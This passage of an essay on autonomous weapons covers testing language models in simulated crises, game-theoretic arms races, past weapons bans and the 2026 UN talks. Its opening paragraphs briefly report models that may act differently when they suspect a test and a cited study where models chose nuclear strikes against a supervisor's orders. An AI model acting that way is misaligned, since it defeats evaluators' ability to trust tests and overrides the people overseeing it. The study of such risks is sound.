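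The effect of role-play also needs to be checked. Payne's briefing described one of the two leaders as unpredictable and prone to dramatic gestures, and Gemini, playing that leader, called its unpredictability "a tool, not just a trait". Payne replies that each model played both leaders and kept its own style. A direct test would give the same crisis to a model playing a ruthless leader and to one advising a cautious government.

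Models may also behave differently if they recognise that they are in a game. Rivera and colleagues did not tell the models that they were in one, and said that their actions would have real-world consequences. Lamparth and colleagues found that stressing the role-playing made no difference to GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, but newer models may be better at recognising a test. A model that suspects a game might take risks to win, or behave unusually well because it expects to be graded. Researchers could test for this by running the same crisis both as an obvious game and as a realistic stream of staff reports.

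Fixed menus of answers make responses easy to count but leave out much of what diplomats do. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of questions, the models chose it in 19% of the answers about crises and in 14 of 24 about arms control. All 14 were proposals to cooperate on certain conditions, an option the original menu lacked. Tests in which models write their own proposals would take longer to score but would be closer to how a staff officer would use a model.

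AI companies replace models faster than researchers can study them. Payne expected newer versions to replace all three models soon, and by December 2026 they had. Newer models are not necessarily safer. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) cites a 2025 study of 12 more recent models. In that study, better reasoning did not prevent catastrophic choices, and nuclear strikes occurred against a supervisor's orders. Armed forces would therefore have to repeat the tests with every new version, using the same instructions, documents and software tools as in service. To be 95% confident that a system recommends a nuclear strike in fewer than one in 1,000 crises, they would need about 3,000 independent runs in which it never did so.

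The most useful experiment on decision support would test officers and software together. Some officers would handle a simulated crisis alone, while others would get advice from a model. The researchers would occasionally make that advice dangerously wrong to see how often officers catch the error rather than approve the advice.

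## Why one side's necessity becomes the other's, and what treaties have done about it

A government can decide how carefully to test its own software, but not how fast its rival's weapons will fire. If the rival removes people from the decision to attack, keeping them in may become a handicap. The government then has a military reason to remove them too, which strengthens the rival's original reason for doing so.

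### A duel between two boats

Suppose two hostile drone boats detect each other at the same moment. The software on each needs 2 seconds to identify the other boat, an operator needs another 10 seconds to approve an attack, and a missile takes 6 seconds to arrive. If both navies require approval, both boats fire after 12 seconds. If one navy drops the requirement, its boat fires after 2 seconds and its missile hits after 8, while the other boat's operator is still deciding.

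The slower navy can now truthfully say that it needs to drop the requirement too. Once it does, both boats fire after 2 seconds and sink each other, as they would have if both had kept their operators. Neither navy has gained anything, and both have lost the 10 seconds in which somebody might have called off the attack. But neither can bring back its operator unless the other does too, because its boat would lose.

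The handicap depends on distance. If the enemy's missile took 60 seconds to arrive, the slower boat would still fire after 12 seconds. Waiting for a human decision prevents the boat from firing only if the decision takes longer than the missile takes to arrive.

Each navy may be right that it needs such weapons given what the other has done, but that does not show that the two navies, taken together, need them. The American targeting doctrine of April 2026 has this weakness where it cites rivals' progress in AI, and so does the British official's remark that adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop. Each navy may also be wrong about what the other has done, since neither can see how the other has set its software. If each wrongly believes that the other has dropped human approval, both will drop it.

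The law of war does little to stop this cycle. Under the rule of proportionality in attack, commanders weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage. On the usual reading, they do not count deaths from a wider war that the attack might start, because those would follow from later decisions by governments and not from the attack itself. Suppose a drone boat can sink a warship with no civilians nearby, but the sinking has a 1 in 20 chance of starting a war that would kill 100,000 civilians. The commander would not weigh that expected loss of 5,000 lives. The law on resorting to force does cover the scale of a state's whole response, but it has no rule about how a navy should configure its boats. A government can order its own commanders to avoid such attacks, but that puts it back at a military disadvantage.

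### When a promise is enough

Whether two rivals can end this cycle by agreement depends on what each would gain by automating alone. Game theorists show this with payoff tables, which list each state's own payoff first and use higher numbers for better outcomes.

In the game they call the prisoner's dilemma, the best outcome for a state is to automate while its rival holds back:

| Prisoner's dilemma | Rival restrains | Rival automates |
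|---|---|---|
| We restrain | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| We automate | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

The stag hunt takes its name from a story of Rousseau's about hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them runs off after a hare. Here the best outcome is for both to hold back:

| Stag hunt | Rival restrains | Rival automates |
|---|---|---|
| We restrain | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| We automate | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

In both games, each state does better if both restrain than if both automate. The difference is in what happens when a state becomes confident that its rival will restrain. Let p be the probability it gives to that. In the stag hunt, its expected payoffs are:

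restrain: 4p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 3p

automate: 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p

Restraint is better whenever p, the probability that the rival restrains itself, is above one half. Assurance of the rival's restraint is therefore enough, and anything that makes that restraint more believable, such as an inspection or a published doctrine, helps. In the prisoner's dilemma, the expected payoffs are 1 + 2p for restraining and 2 + 2p for automating. Automating is better by 1 whatever p is, so even certainty that the rival will restrain itself does not make restraint the better choice.

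States in a prisoner's dilemma need some penalty for cheating, and the obvious one is that the rival will automate too when it finds out. Suppose the rivalry lasts ten years. Mutual restraint brings each state 3 a year, or 30 in all. A state that cheats gets 4 a year until its rival discovers the cheating and 2 a year afterwards. If discovery takes n years, the cheater's total is 4n + 2(10 − n) = 20 + 2n, which exceeds 30 if the cheating stays hidden for more than five years. An agreement of this kind therefore depends on how quickly the states can detect violations.

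Neither table fits missile defence well. A ship's gun that fires automatically at missiles is worth having whatever the rival does, because the missiles are too fast for an operator to respond to. In that respect missile defence resembles the prisoner's dilemma. But the gun hardly harms a rival that isn't planning to attack, so there is no reason to think that both states would prefer a world in which neither had one. A treaty banning automatic missile defence would require states to give up something valuable for very little in return.

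The stag hunt better describes attacks on people, at least in some wars. Infantry move slowly enough for an operator with a working link to approve each strike, so an army gains little by automating if its enemy does not. It has to weigh that gain against the killing of civilians, its own troops and enemies who were trying to surrender, and against the prospect that the enemy will copy the weapon and use it against the army's own soldiers. An army that is short of infantry and faces heavy jamming may instead think that machines hunting soldiers would save its front line, in which case its payoffs are those of the prisoner's dilemma.

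A single army that will automate regardless of what its opponent does is enough to spoil the agreement. Even if the opponent has the payoffs of the stag hunt, it then gets 2 by automating and 1 by restraining itself.

### Why software is hard to inspect

Arms control during the Cold War relied heavily on counting things that satellites and inspectors could see, such as missile silos. The setting that makes a drone wait for approval can't be seen from outside, and an inspector who reads the code one day cannot know what the army will install the next. Armies also have good reason to refuse such inspections, since anyone who knows how a weapon recognises its targets can work out how to fool it.

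Even full access to a weapon's code might not show whether it was designed to spare people or to attack them, because it has to recognise people in either case. Access may also depend on luck, as it did in Zaporizhzhia, where the Russian drone's computer was unencrypted.

Some limits are easier to observe. A rival can see how far from a border a navy keeps its drone boats and roughly how many it has, and wreckage without an antenna is good evidence that nobody was steering. The United States has suggested that states voluntarily tell one another how they apply the law of war to these weapons. According to a United Nations transcript, it told the September preparatory meeting that this would build confidence. Sharing this information could help in a stag hunt, where each side would cooperate if it trusted the other to do the same, but it would not deter a government that gains by cheating.

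### Submarines, blinding lasers and mines

States have cited military need to oppose weapons rules before. The St Petersburg Declaration succeeded because exploding bullets added suffering but no military advantage. Three later rules better show what happens when armies think they are, or might be, giving up an advantage.

A submarine survives by staying hidden. But rules that Germany accepted in 1936 barred submarines from sinking a merchant ship without first putting its passengers and crew in a place of safety, unless the ship refused to stop or resisted a search. Obeying usually meant surfacing. In the Second World War, Britain armed its merchant ships and had them report submarines by radio, which made surfacing even more dangerous, and German submarines sank ships without warning.

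In 1945 and 1946 the International Military Tribunal, a different court from the one that heard the Hostages case, tried Karl Dönitz, who had commanded the submarines, along with other German leaders. The defence argued that the submarine's safety came before rescue and that aircraft had made rescue impossible. The judges replied that this might be so, but the rule was explicit. A commander who could not rescue the crew had to let the ship "pass harmless before his periscope".

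The judges did not hold Dönitz guilty for the attacks on armed British merchant ships, which had become part of the Royal Navy's warning network. They did find that it broke the rules to sink neutral ships in zones Germany had declared. But they did not count the breaches of submarine law when they set his sentence at ten years. Britain had ordered its own forces to sink all ships on sight in the Skagerrak, the strait between Denmark and Norway, and the United States had fought an unrestricted submarine campaign in the Pacific from its first day in the war.

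So necessity failed as a legal argument, but the rule failed too. It had removed most of the submarine's value against enemy trade, and once both sides had broken it, the court would not punish one of them for it. A treaty that required an operator to approve every missile interception would probably last about as long, because it would put warships in much the same position as those submarines.

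The ban on blinding lasers has been more successful. Hays Parks, the American military lawyer who later opposed the ICRC's guidance on minimum force, concluded in 1988 that using lasers against soldiers would be lawful. By 1995 the United States was developing portable lasers and a Chinese company was advertising one that could damage eyes. That October, states adopted a CCW protocol that prohibits lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. It still allows armies to use lasers to measure distances, guide bombs and disable optical equipment, even if they accidentally blind someone.

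The protocol has survived without inspectors, probably because an army gains so little by cheating, since a soldier close enough to blind is usually close enough to shoot. This looks like a stag hunt. The protocol also shows that states can ban the use of a technology against people while keeping it for use against equipment. It is weaker evidence about autonomous weapons, because they could bring far larger advantages.

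Anti-personnel mines are the closest precedent, because a mine is a simple autonomous weapon. The 1997 Ottawa Convention bans mines that explode from "the presence, proximity or contact of a person". It allows a soldier to set off the same explosive charge by remote control, so it forbids leaving the choice of victim to the device. Its members promised never to use such mines "under any circumstances", which rules out military necessity as a justification.

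They did keep a right to leave. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February 2026. Their governments argued that Russia, which never joined, had become a much greater threat and that they could not deny themselves a weapon it used freely. This is a clear example of one side's claim of need creating the other's. Norway also borders Russia but chose to stay, so the threat alone did not determine whether a country left.

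Under the convention, withdrawal takes six months and does not take effect during a war that the departing state is already fighting. Ukraine, already at war, announced in 2025 that it was suspending its obligations instead, which the convention does not provide for. The five states that left changed their commitments openly, as Schmitt thought governments should when a rule no longer suits them. But their departure shows that a ban can lose states that have belonged to it for more than a decade when their main rival stays outside it.

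### What the experts agreed in September 2026

The CCW's expert group spent three years drafting the "elements" that an agreement on autonomous weapons might contain. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the December draft, opens by warning that no element had consensus until all of them did, so states had not committed themselves to any part in advance.

The most disputed phrase was "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The United States prefers "judgement", many other governments prefer "control", and "context-appropriate" allowed the amount of either to vary with the circumstances. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the chair asked delegates in 2025 whether the phrase meant that people could sometimes exercise control indirectly, for instance before the weapon selects a target, and which features of the context should decide how much control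 was needed and when.

Missile defence needs the flexible reading, because the crew makes its decision when it switches the system on. But a commander who sends a drone to hunt people across a district could make the same argument, and the phrase alone doesn't distinguish the two cases.

The draft therefore listed what control involved. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) summarises paragraph 36 as it stood at the start of the final week. The paragraph called for oversight by a responsible chain of command, a means of deactivating the weapon, and limits on the type of target, the area, the duration and the number of engagements. Only a human would be able to change the weapon's targets or mission.

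The adopted version requires "control and human judgement". Human Rights Watch had wanted "human" attached to both nouns, and the new word order might seem to allow control by another machine, as Russia had proposed in 2024. According to a United Nations transcript, Greece told the group that it preferred the earlier wording but could accept the new one because the text makes clear that humans exercise the control. Italy later described the control as direct or indirect, so the flexible reading remains in use.

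The United States and Russia obtained larger changes on the last day. Their diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the text, according to *The Washington Post*, cited in IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*. They removed language requiring the weapons to be "predictable" and "reliable", a provision on ethics, and a requirement that people review targets identified by AI before an attack. They also removed references to explainability and traceability. This matters for verification because investigators need records to find out whether a person or a machine chose a target.

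The newspaper relied on documents and three unnamed people, but several governments have publicly confirmed the general picture. Austria complained that paragraphs had been deleted and that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute. France listed subjects that still needed work, including testing, legal reviews of modified weapons, and limits on a weapon's ability to alter its own mission.

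The chair's summary to the preparatory meeting still includes prohibitions drawn from the law of war, measures on accountability, and a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and its anticipated effects in different circumstances. These elements are not binding, but the American delegate praised the paragraphs on control and judgement as an important advance.

### The argument over a binding treaty

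The United States holds that the law of war already provides a framework and that guidelines would be more suitable than a treaty. In *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, Le Poidevin (2026) reported for Reuters that the US position had hardened over six months and that Russia, India and Turkey supported it. Washington had formally asked at least six countries for support, which one diplomat took as a sign that it was trying to reach consensus.

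At the September meeting, the American delegate also argued that the experts had not finished their work. They had yet to agree on how existing rules apply to these weapons or on when a modified weapon needs a new legal review. The United States wanted a mandate of several years, with more sessions each year and specialist subgroups.

India worried that rules written now might not keep up with fast-changing technology. It did not want a treaty to impede legitimate research or peaceful uses, or to stigmatise new technology. Like Japan and South Korea, it also wanted the talks to stay in the CCW, where the major military powers take part. This matters because an agreement without those powers leaves its members facing the weapons they have given up. Russia's delegate argued that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm that the law of war exists to prevent, and that each state should choose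 its own methods of control.

Supporters of a treaty answer that waiting is also risky. Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, warned that armies would come to depend on the weapons before any law limited them, according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). Austria feared that each country would interpret the existing law in its own way, and said that more discussion would not settle the questions left open by the last week of talks. The ICRC added that police forces might adopt weapons built to target people, and armed groups and criminals might acquire them.

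The United States is right that the text has gaps. France named some of the same ones but concluded that a mandate to negotiate could be the way to fill them. The argument from existing law is partly right, since a reckless strike on civilians is already illegal. But it does not address how one side's military necessity creates the other's, because every step in that process can be lawful.

### The vote in New York and the conference in Geneva

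On 29 October 2026, 163 states in the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, voted for a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument to regulate autonomous weapons, according to Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against, and nine states abstained, including China, Iran and Saudi Arabia. China says it favours a binding instrument when conditions are ripe, but does not say what those conditions are.

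A year earlier, the General Assembly had passed its previous resolution on the subject by 164 votes to six, with seven abstentions, according to United Nations records. That resolution asked the experts only to complete their elements "with a view to future negotiation" (quoted in Stop Killer Robots, 2025). In 2026 nearly as many states were willing to ask for the negotiations themselves.

The vote could not bind the CCW, where any of the 128 members can block a decision. The Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November and stalled the same morning. Russia objected to letting observers, including the European Union and campaign groups, join the debate (The Straits Times, *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*). Campaigners suspected that Russia wanted to avoid criticism of its own weapons in Ukraine. Much of the week's work then took place in private.

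Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted to negotiate a treaty within a year. The United States had proposed a five-year process leading to a non-binding instrument, according to The Times of Israel's *UN to debate rules for ‘killer robots’*. A compromise draft would have started negotiations on a "framework protocol" that mostly restated existing law and left room for further rules. According to Head Topics' *UN killer robots talks run into overtime as Russia blocks consensus*, one diplomat said only one delegation was actively opposing a process focused on negotiations, but Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, insisted that "nobody's innocent" and suggested that others stood behind Russia.

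Accounts differ on who those others were. IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules* names France and Germany among at least 50 countries that wanted a strict timetable for binding rules. *The Guardian*, as relayed in RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень*, lists both, along with Britain, Japan, South Korea and Turkey, among the states that preferred a non-binding deal. France's position in September could fit either account, since France was open to a mandate to negotiate but ready to accept whatever everyone could agree on.

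The conference ended early on Saturday 21 November. *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that states agreed to "elaborate" an instrument. Some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", the conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, said, according to *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* (Yeni Şafak). Through 2027 and 2028, the expert group will work on an instrument about applying the law of war to autonomous weapons, along with other possible measures. It is to recommend the instrument's legal form in 2028, Anews reports, so states have not yet decided whether the instrument will bind them.

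Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Both descriptions are fair, because the group is instructed for the first time to produce an instrument and not just elements of one, but the states that opposed a treaty in 2026 can do so again in 2028.

Supporters could negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, as states did with the mine ban after the CCW restricted mines in 1996 but did not ban them. Canada invited willing states to negotiate a ban, and they finished in little over a year, without Russia, China or the United States. South Africa wants a treaty on autonomous weapons but warned in September against taking the issue out of the CCW. A treaty among willing states might discourage others from using the weapons, but it would not reassure a member whose rival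 had not joined.

The cycle in which one country's autonomous weapons create another's need for them involves fewer countries than the CCW does. According to the *Guardian*, the United States told the conference that Presidents Trump and Xi had discussed the need for human control over autonomous weapons during a summit of Pacific countries. If the two governments could reassure each other, they would remove much of each other's reason to automate. So far, their only public commitment of this kind concerns the decision to use nuclear weapons.

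### Limits that would spare missile defence

The ICRC's August 2026 working paper proposes two rules that would restrict attacks on people without affecting missile defence. The first would ban autonomous weapons that are triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile represents people. Its wording closely follows the mine ban. The second would limit the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships. Earlier drafts of the experts' text included this second rule, but it was dropped before the final session.

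| Weapon | Result under the two rules |
|---|---|
| Ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles | Allowed |
| Drone that searches for air-defence radars | Allowed |
| Drone that searches for tanks | Allowed |
| Drone that searches for civilian trucks in military use | Forbidden |
| Sentry gun that fires at anyone who approaches | Forbidden |
| Drone that searches for soldiers on foot | Forbidden |

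A drone that follows a soldier whom a pilot has marked would also remain legal, because a person has chosen the target. The ICRC treats people and tanks differently because of the risk of error, even though a tank has a crew and an infantryman may be just as dangerous. A person's legal status can change within seconds, while a tank's rarely does.

The ban would mainly hurt armies that are short of infantry. Ukraine could still use machines against Russian armour and keep its human operators for attacks on soldiers, but it could not use machines against soldiers, while Russia might. A treaty could reduce that risk by releasing members from the ban when they fight an enemy that breaks it. Many states joined the 1925 ban on chemical weapons on those terms. This would bring back some of the circularity, because a false accusation could release both sides, but states that feel threatened may be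 less likely to abandon a conditional ban than an absolute one.

Switzerland has said it would accept a mixture of binding and non-binding rules. Such a mixture makes sense because states could make the ban on targeting people binding and leave the details of testing or operator training to guidelines, which they can revise as the technology changes.

Neither of the ICRC's rules would stop two fleets of drone boats from firing on each other, since warships are military by nature. To prevent this, states would need to limit where such boats may operate and how many times they may fire without renewed permission. They could also let a ship intercept missiles automatically but require a person to approve any attack on the vessel that launched them. The experts' mandate for 2027 and 2028 is mainly about applying the law of war, which does not cover the risk of a wider conflict. Any such limits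 would therefore probably have to fall under the mandate's "other possible measures".
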